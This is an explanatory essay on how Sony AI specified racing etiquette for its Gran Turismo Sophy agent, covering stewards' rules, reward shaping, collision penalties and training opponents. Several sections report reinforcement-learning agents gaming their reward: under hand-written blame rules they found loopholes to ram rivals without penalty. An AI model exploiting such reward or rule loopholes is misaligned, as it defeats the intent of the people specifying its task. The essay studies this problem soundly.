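# Specifying etiquette and sportsmanship for learned agents in commercial games

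## What is sportsmanship in a game, and why is it hard to write down?

Sportsmanship means competing hard while respecting a game's rules, its customs and the other players. In video games, it long applied only to people, because computer-controlled opponents did what programmers had scripted. Most games still ship with a scripted "built-in AI". *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) identifies its usual methods as finite state machines and behaviour trees, which are hand-made charts of what a character does in each situation. Some games now also contain learned agents, whose behaviour comes from training. Players expect these agents to compete fairly, much as they would expect people to, and developers have to put that expectation into a form a program can learn from.

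The best-documented attempt to specify sportsmanship for a learned agent is Gran Turismo Sophy, a racing agent that Sony AI built with Polyphony Digital, the studio behind the Gran Turismo driving games. Sophy raced champion players of Gran Turismo Sport in 2021. In the later Gran Turismo 7, players can choose between Sophy and the built-in AI on some tracks, according to the *Custom Race* page of the game's online manual. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) divides a racer's skill into car control, tactics, etiquette and strategy. It describes racing's sportsmanship rules as "highly refined, but imprecisely specified", and this imprecision makes them hard to write down.

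### What a game prevents, forbids and expects

The game engine, the software that simulates the cars and the track, makes some misconduct impossible. For example, no player or agent can brake harder than the simulated physics allow, so nobody has to write a rule about it.

Written rules forbid some moves that the game engine allows. The Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA) governs world motor sport, and its *Olympic Virtual Series* (2021) regulations for a Gran Turismo Sport event allow a driver who is defending a position to change direction only once.

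Etiquette covers what the rules leave open. It consists of soft norms, which are expectations that people recognise and enforce by judgement but have not defined exactly. For example, if a driver accidentally nudges a rival wide and takes the place, other drivers expect that driver to slow down and give it back. Under the 2021 regulations, stewards may punish a driver for gaining an advantage from a collision, but the regulations contain no instruction to return the place.

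These borders move when a studio turns a norm into physics or rule-makers write a custom into the rules. Gran Turismo 7, for example, has a "ghosting" setting that makes spinning cars transparent, so that nobody can hit them. Leaving a rival room in a corner is the textbook case of racing etiquette, and the 2021 regulations require a driver to leave one car's width once at least a third of the following car is alongside. For real Formula 1 races, the FIA's *Driving Standards Guidelines* (2026) set a stricter standard, which a car with only a third of its length alongside would not meet. A driver overtaking on the inside earns room only if the front axle is at least level with the other car's mirror before and at the apex (the innermost point of the corner). On the outside, the front axle must be ahead of the other car's front axle.

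The 2021 text is inconsistent. One article permits a single change of direction in defence, but the list of punishable incidents sets the threshold at "more than 2", so a driver who changes direction exactly twice breaks the article without reaching that threshold. This may matter little in practice, since the list is open-ended and its last item is "Other unsportsmanlike conduct". PlayStation's *Terms and Conditions Gran Turismo World Series 2026 Competition* has a similar catch-all. Entrants must follow the spirit of "fair play", which the terms do not define, and the promoter may disqualify them at its sole discretion.

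### How stewards judge contact

Someone has to decide which conduct a catch-all rule covers. In racing this is the steward, a human referee who reviews incidents and decides which driver, if any, to penalise. F1 Sim Racing's *Round 8 Penalty Notice* (2024), from a championship raced on simulators, contains a typical verdict. The stewards watched the video, including the view from every driver's seat, and found that car 79 had not left "adequate racing room" for car 5, a finding that depended entirely on what counted as "adequate". They added three seconds to the race time of car 79's driver and one point to his licence record.

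When two cars touch, stewards first ask whose fault it was. The FIA's 2026 guidelines give them ten questions. Recorded data can answer a few, such as how worn each car's tyres were or whether a driver came off the brakes to get alongside. Others require judgements about the people involved, such as whether the move was "optimistic", whether anyone tried to avoid the collision, and what the drivers could "reasonably see, know, or anticipate".

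Severity and consequence come next. The FIA's *Guidelines for Penalties and Points* (2025) grade a Formula 1 collision by both, and by intent:

| What the stewards find | Guideline penalty in a race | Licence points |
|---|---|---|
| The driver caused a collision | 10 seconds as a baseline, 5 with mitigating circumstances, or heavier penalties served in the pit lane | 3 |
| The collision had no immediate and obvious sporting consequence | Reprimand, 5 seconds or 10 seconds | 0 to 3 |
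| The driver appeared to act deliberately or recklessly | A ten-second stop in the pits, or more than 30 seconds | 4 |

In the FIA's *2026 Formula 1 Penalty Guidelines* (2026) a note adds that a mere touch or "kiss" may bring no penalty at all.

Two bumps that look alike on a sensor can end very differently. Suppose a car taps the rear of the car in front at the same speed, in the same corner, on two different laps. On the first lap, the car in front wobbles and carries on, and the stewards let it go. On the second, it spins and loses six places, so a ten-second penalty is the natural starting point. But if the driver in front had braked far earlier than anyone would for that corner, the blame may shift to that driver, because the 2021 regulations also list braking where none is necessary as an incident.

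The penalty for a foul can depend heavily on intent. In 2025 Max Verstappen's car hit George Russell's in a Formula 1 race, and Verstappen received the ordinary penalty of ten seconds and three licence points. Some critics thought he had done it on purpose. According to The Race's *All you need to know about a big F1 penalty guidelines reveal*, a finding that he had would have brought a fourth point and with it an automatic one-race ban.

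Formula 1's experience in 2025 suggests that better guidelines would not settle these disputes. In Brazil that year, stewards gave Oscar Piastri a ten-second penalty for a three-car collision because he was not far enough alongside and his front wheel had locked under braking, which they took as a sign of an over-ambitious move. According to the Motorsport.com article *FIA reveals tweaks to F1 2026 driver guidelines after Qatar meeting*, the penalty was correct by the guidelines but still controversial, since many drivers thought that another car had closed off his space. Critics complained that stewards were applying the guidelines too rigidly. The 2026 version was therefore loosened, so that a locked wheel no longer necessarily implies a loss of control, and it recognises that a car in the middle of a pass "cannot simply 'disappear'". The FIA (2026) describes both sets of guidelines as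 "of no regulatory value", so even after years of work by specialists, and with extensive video evidence available, the written standard for contact is still only advice to a human judge.

### Do the rules make the game?

Philosophers of sport have argued over whether this gap between the written rules and practice is a defect or part of what a game is. Formalists such as Bernard Suits hold that the written rules constitute the game. On this view, a person who knowingly breaks the rules of chess has stopped playing chess and so cannot win.

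Fred D'Agostino replied in "The Ethos of Games" (1981) that formalism misdescribes sport as people play it. Basketball's rules make contact a foul, but players and officials let much of it pass because strict enforcement would make the game duller. He argued that every game has an ethos, a set of unofficial conventions that determine how its rules apply in practice, and that some conduct can therefore break the rules and still be acceptable.

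In "Internalism and Internal Values in Sport" (2000), Robert Simon raised the concern that conventions can be bad. If a practice belongs to the game just because players accept it, nobody has grounds within the game for calling it unfair. Simon looked for those grounds in the principles that make a sport worth playing, such as that it should be a real test of skill.

Racing stewards behave more as D'Agostino describes than as a strict formalist would want. Wurman and colleagues note that a little accidental contact is common and that people in the sport accept it. The dispute also matters in practice to anyone training an agent. If the formalists are right, the rulebook is enough, at least in principle. If D'Agostino is right, part of the game is missing from the rulebook, and developers must get it from players and officials. If Simon is also right, they cannot simply copy what players do.

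### How Gran Turismo grades its human drivers

Polyphony Digital faced a version of this problem before it had any learned agent. Stewards cannot watch every online race between strangers, so the company assessed sportsmanship by counting events.

Gran Turismo's *Rewards and Ratings*, another page of the Gran Turismo 7 manual, describes a Driver Rating, which measures a player's speed, and a Sportsmanship Rating, which measures their manners on the track. The Sportsmanship Rating runs from E up through D, C, B and A to S, and everybody starts at B. Drivers earn points for completing sections of a race without incident and lose them for things such as hitting other cars, and the game updates the rating after each race. If a driver's Sportsmanship Rating is below a required standard, their Driver Rating will not rise however good their results are. The game uses both ratings to choose a player's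 opponents, as Gran Turismo's *How to Enjoy Fair and Fun Online Racing* explains, so drivers with poor manners tend to race one another.

Penalties during a race work automatically too. In the 2021 event, a penalised car slowed down by itself after crossing a line on the track and became a ghost until the penalty ended. Players who set up their own races against computer opponents can turn the penalty for car contact on or off in a menu.

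The Sportsmanship Rating is a proxy measure, a countable quantity that stands in for a judgement about conduct. It is easy to compute and can run constantly, but it doesn't account for fault. Kotaku Australia's *Gran Turismo Sport Will Turn You Into A Ghost Car* observed that the early system penalised both drivers for accidents and deliberate hits alike. Polyphony kept adjusting the system, and Gran Turismo's *Online Penalty Adjustments Notice (20 March)* (2020) announced another change to the algorithm that judges light contact and collisions. Three years later, TechRadar's *A year on, Gran Turismo 7's penalty system is still fundamentally broken* complained that the successor game's system still failed too often.

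In 2022 Gran Turismo players found a loophole, meaning behaviour that scores well under a formula while defeating its purpose. The game normally penalises drivers who lean on a wall to get round a corner faster. GTPlanet's *Gran Turismo Driver Points Wiped After Widespread “Wall Riding” in Online Series* reported that drivers escaped this penalty if another car touched theirs just before they hit the barrier. Presumably the exemption existed to protect people whom others had shoved into the wall. Drivers racing for the same manufacturer began bumping each other deliberately to trigger it. According to Gran Turismo's notice, the organisers set that round's points to zero for every manufacturer in two regions. They also rewrote the list of forbidden actions. The case illustrates Simon's worry, because the practice was cheating even though many drivers had accepted it.

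### One car, one corner

A computer is driving a car toward a slow corner at 180 km/h, and the rival just ahead is about to brake.

A programmer writing a built-in AI might specify a braking point and an instruction to brake sooner if another car is close. A learned agent instead has a policy, a trained function that turns what the agent observes into its next action. Sophy's policy took in the track ahead and the position, speed and acceleration of nearby cars, and it output a steering angle and an amount of throttle or brake ten times a second.

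The policy comes from reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a score. The reward function is the formula that scores each moment of driving, and training pushes the policy towards the largest long-run total. Li and colleagues give the standard definition of that total:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Sophy's γ was 0.9896 at ten steps a second, so a reward one second away kept about 90% of its weight and a reward ten seconds away about 35%. The agent could therefore give up speed now for a better exit from the corner, but rewards at the end of the race had very little effect on its choices until the end was near.

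Suppose a racing agent earns one point per metre of progress, and braking late and shoving a rival wide gains it 30 metres over the next few seconds. It will learn to shove, because nothing in its score concerns the rival. Developers can change this through reward shaping, which means adding terms to the reward function to influence how the agent plays, beyond whether it wins. A negative term that discourages one kind of behaviour is called a penalty term. With a 10-point penalty for contact, the agent still gains 20 points by shoving. With a 500-point penalty, it may start braking whenever another car comes near, because it loses the same number of points when the other driver is to blame for a collision.

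The right penalty for a collision depends on who caused the contact and how much it mattered, but the game did not supply that information. Sophy received a signal that contact had occurred, but not whether a steward would have punished it. Sony AI's engineers combined several collision penalties after their attempts to assign blame failed.

Imitation learning avoids the formula by training the agent to reproduce recordings of how people drove through the corner. The agent learns their braking points and perhaps their courtesy, along with any habit of shoving in the recordings. Developers can also leave part of the choice open with a style parameter, a number given to the trained agent during play that changes how it pursues its goal. Raising the number might make the car try to pass through the gap instead of following its rival through the corner.

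### Why winning is not enough

Sportsmanship matters to a studio because it wants more from an agent than winning. Games use computer players, as Li and colleagues point out, because people drop out, because finding human opponents takes time, and because many players want to play alone. In each case the agent is there for the benefit of the human player. In October 2021, Sophy beat four top drivers, who could not catch it once it had a small lead. That is a good research result, but most players would find such a race dull. Excessive courtesy also spoils a race, because racers who are "too polite" are easily beaten, according to Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022). The publisher's page on Sophy leads its testimonials with the champion Takuma Miyazono, who told Gran Turismo that he "completely forgot" he was playing against an AI and that it was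 "really fun". Such testimonials are weak evidence that the agent was fun, but they show what the publisher wanted from it.

Enjoyment depends partly on legibility, which is how easily a human player can tell what an agent is doing and will do next. In the corner above, a following driver judges what the car ahead will do from its line and braking. Igor Fraga, another champion who raced against Sophy, said it took lines through corners that human drivers had never realised were possible. Such a line may be clean and still surprise the driver alongside, who has to guess where the car is going.

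Fairness concerns the terms of the contest. A race is fair in this sense when the result depends on skills that both sides can exercise, and neither has an advantage that the other would reject as unrelated to driving. A race against an agent with perfect manners can still be unfair, for instance if the agent sees the cars behind it as clearly as those in front while its human rival has to check a mirror.

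## How was Gran Turismo Sophy taught not to ram other cars?

Sophy's training began with a reward for speed. At every step, the agent earned points for the distance it had covered along the centre line of the track. *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fuchs, Song and colleagues, 2020) had used this reward for cars driving alone, because a lap time is available only once a lap and makes it hard to tell which actions produced it.

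They also needed a penalty for hitting walls. When every contact carried the same fixed penalty, the agent ignored it if it was small, and braked to a halt and stayed there if it was large. They made the penalty depend on the car's kinetic energy instead, so that a slow scrape drew a small penalty and a fast crash drew a large one. Penalties for hitting other cars caused similar trouble and were harder to set, because the other car may be at fault.

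### The first penalty made the agent timid

For its first tests against skilled drivers at Polyphony Digital, Sony AI penalised the agent whenever it was involved in a collision. The agent became overcautious and sometimes braked while another car was passing it, gave way when rivals came near, and braked too early when following another car. The engineers worried that human opponents would learn to get past the agent by driving at it, knowing it would yield.

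Because the agent lost points even when another driver was to blame, it could avoid penalties only by keeping away from rivals. To show the effect more clearly, Sony AI trained an agent with very large collision penalties and raced it against people and the built-in AI. This agent pulled over to the side of the road, waited for everyone to pass, and then drove around the track alone.

This is a silly way to race but a sensible way to maximise such a score, as some rough arithmetic shows. With Sophy's γ of 0.9896 and ten decisions a second, the weights on all its future rewards add up to

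1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ) = 1 / 0.0104 ≈ 96 steps, or 9.6 seconds.

Sophy in effect planned about ten seconds ahead, because rewards beyond that point still counted, but less and less. Sophy could lap the Circuit de la Sarthe, the Le Mans track, in about 193 seconds, so ten seconds is roughly a twentieth of a lap.

Suppose a car at 180 km/h earns one point per metre. It covers five metres per decision, so its total discounted future reward is about 480 points. Stopping at the roadside for ten seconds would lose it about 310 of them, ignoring the time needed to get back up to speed. If driving in the pack carries a 5% chance of contact and the penalty for contact is 10,000 points, staying in the pack loses 500 points on average, so pulling over is the better choice. With a penalty of 1,000 points, the average loss falls to 50, and the agent should race.

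### Rules about blame made it aggressive

To penalise the agent only for collisions that it caused, Sony AI considered training a classifier, a program that learns to sort cases into categories from examples that people have labelled. The classifier would have used the data from a collision to predict which car, if either, was to blame. The team dropped the idea because it did not have enough labelled collisions to train it.

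The engineers then wrote rules by hand, using the data they did have and their conversations with esports stewards. They tried several variations, but each produced an agent that found a loophole and could hit other cars without a penalty. Wurman and colleagues report that as they tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting policies much too aggressive.

For example, suppose a rule always blames the car behind when two cars in line collide. The rule would settle many real cases correctly, but an agent in the lead could brake in the middle of a corner and let the follower run into it without being penalized. The follower may well spin. If the engineers added an exception for leaders who brake unusually hard, the agent would learn to brake just below that threshold. Human players did much the same in 2022, when they bumped each other on purpose to escape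 Gran Turismo's penalty for riding the wall.

Just over a week before Sophy's first public races in July 2021, Sony AI tested its latest agents against some of Polyphony's best drivers. The agents crashed into cars to push them out of the way and too aggressively blocked drivers who tried to pass. The feedback was that the agents would be disqualified from the July races for poor sportsmanship.

Sony AI had little time to fix this. According to Wurman and colleagues, a policy that could drive in traffic took between 7 and 12 days to train, so the team presumably had time for one more round. It mainly changed the reward function, where it brought back a penalty for any collision, made it small, and added larger penalties for especially bad ones. It then trained a new batch of agents and ran further tests to pick the best. At the event the agents received two collision infractions and one warning,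 while the human drivers received one infraction.

### What the reward function contained

Wurman and colleagues describe the reward function as a hand-tuned weighted sum of eight components, with separate weights for each of the three tracks Sophy raced on. Sarthe, where the cars exceeded 300 km/h, also had a slightly different set of components.

| Component | What it adds or subtracts at each step |
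|---|---|
| Course progress | Adds the metres gained along the centre line, but nothing while the car is off the course |
| Off-course penalty | Subtracts time off the course multiplied by squared speed (at Sarthe, by plain speed, and doubled at the first and final chicanes) |
| Wall penalty | Subtracts time against a wall multiplied by squared speed |
| Tyre-slip penalty | Subtracts points when tyres slide in a direction other than the one they point in (not used at Sarthe) |
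| Passing bonus | Adds metres gained on nearby opponents and subtracts metres lost to them |
| Any-collision penalty | Subtracts a fixed amount for contact with another car |
| Rear-end penalty | Subtracts the squared difference in velocity when the agent hits a car in front |
| Unsporting-collision penalty | Subtracts a further fixed amount for contact that the agent probably caused (Sarthe only) |

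Half of these keep the car on the road and under control and stop it from taking shortcuts. They have nothing to do with other drivers. For example, according to Sony AI's *Training the World's Fastest Gran Turismo Racer*, an agent without the off-track penalty might learn to cut the corners at Sarthe.

The passing bonus is there because progress alone did not make the agent want to win. Behind a fast enough rival, it learned to follow and collect its points without risking a crash. Song, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Overtaking in Gran Turismo Sport Using Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, had already trained agents with a reward for overtaking, and Sony AI adopted the idea. Let dᵢ be the distance in metres to opponent i along the centre line before a step, counted as positive if the opponent is ahead, and let dᵢ′ be the distance after it. Then

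passing bonus = Σᵢ (dᵢ − dᵢ′) × nᵢ

where nᵢ is 1 if the opponent is no more than 20 metres behind or 40 metres ahead at the start or the end of the step, and 0 otherwise.

The bonus gives the agent points for gaining ground on another car and takes them away for losing ground. If it rewarded only gains, an agent could collect points repeatedly by dropping back 30 metres and catching up again. With the penalty, the agent loses 30 points and then earns 30 that are worth slightly less, because later rewards are discounted. The penalty also gives the agent a reason to defend its position.

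The three collision terms, before weighting, are

any-collision = −1 if the agent touched any opponent during the step, and 0 otherwise

rear-end = −Σᵢ cᵢ × aᵢ × ‖v − vᵢ‖²

unsporting-collision = −1 if any contact in the step was unsporting, and 0 otherwise.

In the rear-end term, cᵢ is 1 if the agent touched opponent i, aᵢ is 1 if that opponent was in front, and v and vᵢ are the velocities of the agent and the opponent. Hitting two cars in front at once counts twice in this term but only once in the any-collision term. On a straight, contact is unsporting if the agent ran into the back of an opponent or sideswiped it. In a curve, any contact is unsporting unless an opponent ran into the back of the agent.

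So Sony AI still relied partly on blame. The unsporting-collision term is a rough blame rule that, in corners, treats the agent as at fault unless another car hit it from behind. The rear-end term is another, and it assigns fault to the follower even if the leader braked for no reason. Unlike in the failed versions, the agent is still penalized for contact that neither rule catches.

In Nature's *Peer Review File*, one referee doubted whether any of this deserved to be called etiquette, remarking that the paper spends many paragraphs on the subject but seems to mean only that certain collisions are not allowed. Sony AI's team replied that racing allows some collisions, depending on the context, and that this was among the hardest things in the project to quantify. The team is right about racing, but the referee has a point about the reward function. None of its eight components concerns leaving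 a rival room or giving back a place after an accidental nudge. An agent that forced a rival off the track without touching the other car would incur no collision penalty and could receive a passing bonus.

### When ramming pays

The passing bonus rewards the agent for passing other cars, so it also gives the agent a reason to shove them. Whether the agent learns to shove depends on the relative sizes of the reward terms.

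Suppose the agent hits the car in front and the contact lasts one step. Before weighting, the rear-end term is 2² = 4 units if the agent is closing at 2 metres per second and 10² = 100 units at 10 metres per second. The any-collision term is 1 unit at either speed, and would be 5 units for a half-second scrape at any speed.

The passing bonus works against this. An agent that starts 40 metres behind a rival and finishes 20 metres ahead gains about 60 units, the most it can earn from one pass. Wrecking the rival completely earns no more, since the bonus stops once the other car is more than 20 metres behind. In a more typical shove, the agent might start 5 metres behind and finish 20 metres ahead, gaining 25 units.

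We need weights to compare the two sides. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the defaults for a later Sony AI agent in Gran Turismo 7: 1.0 for progress, 0.5 for overtaking, and 0.5 for a collision penalty based on squared speed difference. The sums below use those weights and leave out the fixed penalty for now.

| Closing speed | Penalty before weighting | Penalty after weighting | Net result of a 25 m gain | Net result of a 60 m gain |
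|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 4 | 2 | +10.5 | +28 |
| 5 m/s | 25 | 12.5 | 0 | +17.5 |
| 10 m/s | 100 | 50 | −37.5 | −20 |

Because the two weights are equal, the penalty for ramming matches the reward for the metres gained when the closing speed is the square root of that distance, which is 5 metres per second for 25 metres and 7.7 for 60. The squared term therefore strongly deters heavy crashes but does little to prevent gentle shoves. Simply making it much larger would be a mistake, because Wurman and colleagues found that the squared-speed terms could already produce values big enough to make training unstable, and they had to limit the size of the updates to the network that predicts future rewards.

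The table assumes that the agent's only alternative is to stay behind, but a skilled driver can often wait and pass cleanly. Suppose a clean pass will be possible in two seconds. After twenty steps the bonus keeps 81% of its value, so a 25-metre gain is worth 12.5 points now or about 10.1 points later. Shoving at 2 metres per second gains 2.4 points by bringing the pass forward and loses 2. The net gain is only 0.4 points, so a fixed penalty of half a point for the contact would make waiting the better choice. A small penalty can therefore deter an agent that knows how to overtake, but it may not deter one that doesn't.

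These figures leave out any speed the agent loses in the impact. They also leave out the stewards' penalties, because their verdicts played no part in the reward function. Even if the game had supplied those verdicts, a penalised car serves its penalty by slowing to 100 km/h in set zones of the track, which could easily be more than ten seconds away. Because the agent plans ten seconds ahead, the reward function has to penalise a collision at about the time it happens.

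The short horizon also affected Sophy's tactics. J. Christian Gerdes, another of the referees for Nature, noticed that three Sophy cars had fallen behind in one of the July races because they kept fighting each other. An experienced driver would have followed the car ahead and caught up with the pack first. Gerdes attributed this to the short horizon of the passing reward, and Sony AI's team agreed that Sophy was a tactical racer that could not think strategically. Wurman and colleagues also mention that Sophy would aggressively try to pass a car that was about to serve a penalty, when it could have waited and driven past.

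### Why ignoring fault worked, and what it cost

Penalizing the agent for every collision, whoever is at fault, produces better manners than rules that try to assign blame, because those rules sometimes misjudge fault and the agent can learn in training to exploit their mistakes.

Any blame rule will sometimes be wrong. If it penalises the agent for a collision that was someone else's fault, the agent loses some points and becomes a little more careful, and this kind of mistake stays roughly as common as it was. If it excuses a collision that was the agent's fault, the agent learns that it can move a rival without being penalised, and training will make it do so more often. A rule that matched the stewards' decisions on about 99% of past collisions could therefore still be wrong about most of the collisions that an agent trained on it would cause.

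The agent received a fixed penalty for every contact, so it could not find a type of collision that went unpunished. Sony AI credits this penalty with closing the loopholes. The other two terms could then apply only to clear-cut fouls, penalizing them further without making the agent overcautious around other cars in general.

The penalties brought back some of the agent's earlier timidity. In its replies to Nature, Sony AI's team admitted that the July agent had been timid around other cars. Once, at Sarthe, it slowed down and moved over to let Tomoaki Yamanaka past. The team explained that if the penalties are too strong, the agent avoids passing and gives up its line to get out of an opponent's way. Raising the any-collision penalty at Sarthe had the same effect, which is why that track had the unsporting-collision term. The term let the engineers punish more fouls without also increasing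 the agent's penalty for being hit.

By the rematch in October 2021, the agent was much bolder, although the any-collision penalty was still in place. Sony AI attributes this to better training opponents and greater skill at driving close to other cars. That skill came from larger networks, better algorithms, and a change in how the agent perceived its rivals.

The engineers tried three ways of representing nearby cars to the agent. In the first, the game cast up to two dozen imaginary rays from the agent's car and measured how far each went before it met an opponent. The rays could miss a car that was between two of them or behind another car, and the distances did not directly show whether an opponent was speeding up or slowing down. The second design divided the space around the agent into a grid and recorded the speed and position of the nearest car in each cell. This hid any other car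 in the same cell, and a rival who moved a few centimetres across a boundary could abruptly change the agent's predictions. The final version used two lists, one of cars ahead and one of cars behind, ordered from nearest to farthest. It covered 60 metres in front, or 75 at Sarthe, and 20 metres behind.

An agent that can't tell whether the car in front is braking has good reason to keep its distance, whatever the penalty for hitting it. One with better information can race closely and still avoid contact. Sony AI illustrates this with a moment from the October event when a Sophy car was side by side with an opponent on a straight. When the cars are moved closer together, the agent still predicts the highest reward for driving straight, but its predicted reward for turning into the other car drops sharply.

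The start of the race at Sarthe remained a problem, because eight cars set off from a standstill and reached the first chicane together. Wurman and colleagues tried many variations of the reward function before one produced a policy that their test drivers accepted and that did not lose too many places. In October they used that policy for the first 2,100 metres and then switched to a slightly more competitive one. Even so, the Sophy car in pole position collided with a human driver in the first chicane and slid off the course.

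### What happened without the penalties

To check that the collision penalties were responsible for Sophy's manners, Wurman and colleagues ran an ablation, in which they removed some or all of the penalties and compared the results. They trained three versions of the agent with the October setup: one with all the collision penalties, one without the any-collision penalty, and one with none. Teams of four then raced at Sarthe against four copies of the October Sophy, and each result is an average over ten seven-lap races.

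The researchers recorded the team score and the number of "questionable collisions". Eight cars shared 39 points, so a team score of 19.5 would be a tie. The researchers define questionable collisions only as "a rough indication of possible penalties". In its account of a companion experiment on training opponents, Sony AI describes the same kind of count as the collisions that an agent may have caused, and calls them unsporting. This proxy measure sounds very close to the rule behind the unsporting-collision penalty.

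The agents became notably more aggressive as the researchers removed penalties. The test drivers and stewards judged both reduced versions much too unsportsmanlike, including the one that kept the more selective penalties and lacked only the penalty for any collision.

The judgment of the stewards and drivers matters more here than the count. If the count uses something like the unsporting-collision rule, the full version had trained to avoid exactly what the researchers were counting, so it would score well even if it had found other ways to be unpleasant. When a referee for Nature asked what "unsportsmanlike" precisely meant, Sony AI's team answered that it had no precise definition. The team had used proxy measures that pointed in roughly the right direction, along with the impressions of very good drivers, and the criteria remained subjective. The stewards and drivers could object to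 things the proxy measures missed, and their judgment agreed with the count. The experiment covers only one track, and the opponents were copies of Sophy, which drive more predictably than people do.

### How the reward function changed later

Sony AI has since gone back to judging blame. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) lists the reward components of a more recent Sophy, which was used as a baseline. A single "complex penalty that tries to determine collision fault" has replaced the rear-end and unsporting-collision terms. If the agent is at fault, it loses points in proportion to the squared difference in velocity. The newer Sophy keeps the progress reward, the passing reward, the wall penalty and the penalty for leaving the course, which now applies as soon as one tyre is off. The discount factor is still 0.9896, so the agent plans about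 ten seconds ahead, as before.

This looks like the approach that failed in 2021, except that it keeps the constant penalty for any collision, so the agent is still penalized for contact that the fault rule wrongly excuses. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) also combines a fixed penalty for contact with one based on squared speed difference, but its speed-based penalty applies no matter who is to blame. Sony AI's researchers evidently differ on whether a fault rule is worth having, but they have kept the fixed penalty in both cases.

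The newer Sophy has also lost its tyre-slip penalty and gained two penalties for erratic steering. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (Vasco, Seno and colleagues, 2024) gives formulas for penalties of this kind, which the researchers used for a car driving alone. One is the change in steering angle since the previous step, −|θₜ − θₜ₋₁|. The other applies when the car turns sharply one way and then sharply the other in consecutive steps. Vasco and colleagues wanted to discourage inconsistent decisions, but smoother steering may also help a driver alongside guess where the car is going. In *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026) put a penalty region around each opponent, and the region's size can change while the agent races.

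Muslimani and colleagues provide the best evidence on the weights. Experts watched videos of races and ranked the driving from most aggressive to most timid, and the researchers used a learning method to find collision and overtaking weights that would reproduce each preference. They then trained new agents with those weights and raced them over three laps of Sarthe in 552 different cars. The agents started last, behind 19 cars driven by the built-in AI.

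To produce timid driving, the researchers set the overtaking weight to zero and raised the collision weight from the default 0.5 to 2.4. The resulting agents hit fewer cars, attempted fewer passes and finished significantly further back than the default agent. To produce aggressive driving, the researchers cut the collision weight almost to zero and raised the overtaking weight to 2.7. Those agents collided and left the track significantly more often than the default agent, but they did not attempt significantly more passes or finish significantly higher. The researchers suggest that heavy contact spun the agents' own cars and that running wide slowed them down. The researchers had also selected the policies that showed each style most strongly, which probably exaggerates the differences in behavior.

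## Why did the choice of training opponents change the agent's manners?

An agent learns how to treat other cars from the cars it meets in training, so Sophy's manners depended on its opponents as well as its reward function. The simplest way to supply opponents is self-play, in which an agent competes against copies of itself. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that the copies always match the agent's skill as it improves. Self-play produced superhuman programs for chess and Go, but Sony AI found it inadequate for racing.

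### Copies do not brake early

Wurman and colleagues give the example of a difficult corner, where a human driver may brake a fraction of a second earlier than Sophy would. If Sophy is following and has not allowed for this, it hits the human's car, and the stewards penalise Sophy. An opponent's poor choice can therefore earn you a penalty in racing, whereas in chess or Go it can only help you.

Braking a tenth of a second early can cause a collision. Suppose two cars approach a corner at 50 metres per second (180 km/h) and slow to 20. If the leader brakes a tenth of a second early, it starts slowing and reaches corner speed 5 metres sooner. In effect, it covers 5 metres at 20 metres per second instead of 50, and so arrives 0.15 seconds late. At corner speed that is 3 metres, so a follower who planned to enter the corner 2 metres behind will hit the leader.

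Copies of Sophy brake at nearly the same point, so an agent that trains only with copies can learn to follow them closely with few collisions. Wurman and colleagues note that eight Sophy cars might get through the first chicane at Sarthe fairly smoothly, but starts against people always involved some bumping.

Unfamiliar driving can also make an agent too timid. According to Sony AI's *How to Train Your Race Car* (2022), in late tests against people, agents moved aside when a human car lunged at them from a safe distance, a move no AI opponent had ever made against them.

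Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) have since measured the same weakness in simulated road traffic in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. A driving policy they trained purely by self-play collided in 1.0% of test scenarios when copies of it drove the other cars, and in 2.7% when the other cars followed recordings of human drivers. The recorded cars cannot react and sometimes drive into the agent from behind, but the agent was at fault in 2.1% of those scenarios.

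*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) scored a self-play driving policy out of 100 in difficult traffic. The policy averaged 59.5 among cars driven by the same kind of policy, 46.7 among simple rule-based drivers and 38.8 among recorded human drivers. Self-play probably doesn't explain all of the drop from 46.7 to 38.8, because rule-based planners also did worse among the recorded drivers.

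### Three groups of opponents

Sony AI's remedy was to use a mix of opponents, combining the game's relatively slow built-in AI with trained agents that the engineers had picked from earlier experiments.

To test how much the mixture mattered, the team trained 15 agents from scratch, five against each of three groups of opponents: the built-in AI alone, earlier agents prone to causing accidents, and the mixture that the October Sophy had trained with. The new agents then raced in teams against the October Sophy at Sarthe, in the same format as the collision-penalty test, so 19.5 points was again a tie.

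The agents that trained with the mixture of opponents scored the most points and had the fewest questionable collisions. Wurman and colleagues plot these results on axes that run from 10 to 25 points and from 0 to 50 questionable collisions. In their plot of the experiment that removed collision penalties, the collision axis extends to 120, so removing the penalties apparently did more harm than changing the opponents.

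The agents trained only against the built-in AI earned middling scores and caused many collisions. Wurman and colleagues call them too aggressive. Sony AI's explanation is that the built-in AI's behavior did not vary enough for the agents to learn to drive around anyone else, which sounds more like incompetence than hostility. A move that is safe beside a slow, predictable car may be a foul beside a fast one that defends its position.

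The agents that trained against accident-prone opponents had the opposite problem. They learned that being near another car usually led to a collision, so they kept away and were not very competitive. Sony AI called this "learned helplessness", a psychology term for giving up after repeated harm one could not prevent.

A made-up example shows why keeping away made sense. Suppose a pass is worth 20 points and any contact brings a 100-point penalty, whoever is at fault. If driving alongside a rival carries a 5% risk of contact, the expected penalty is 5 points, and the agent should pass. If the rival tends to swerve into anything beside it and the risk is 30%, the expected penalty is 30 points, and the agent should stay back. Better driving might lower the risk a little, but most of it comes from the other car. The agents that stayed back were still not the cleanest, perhaps because they had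 little practice racing closely with sensible drivers.

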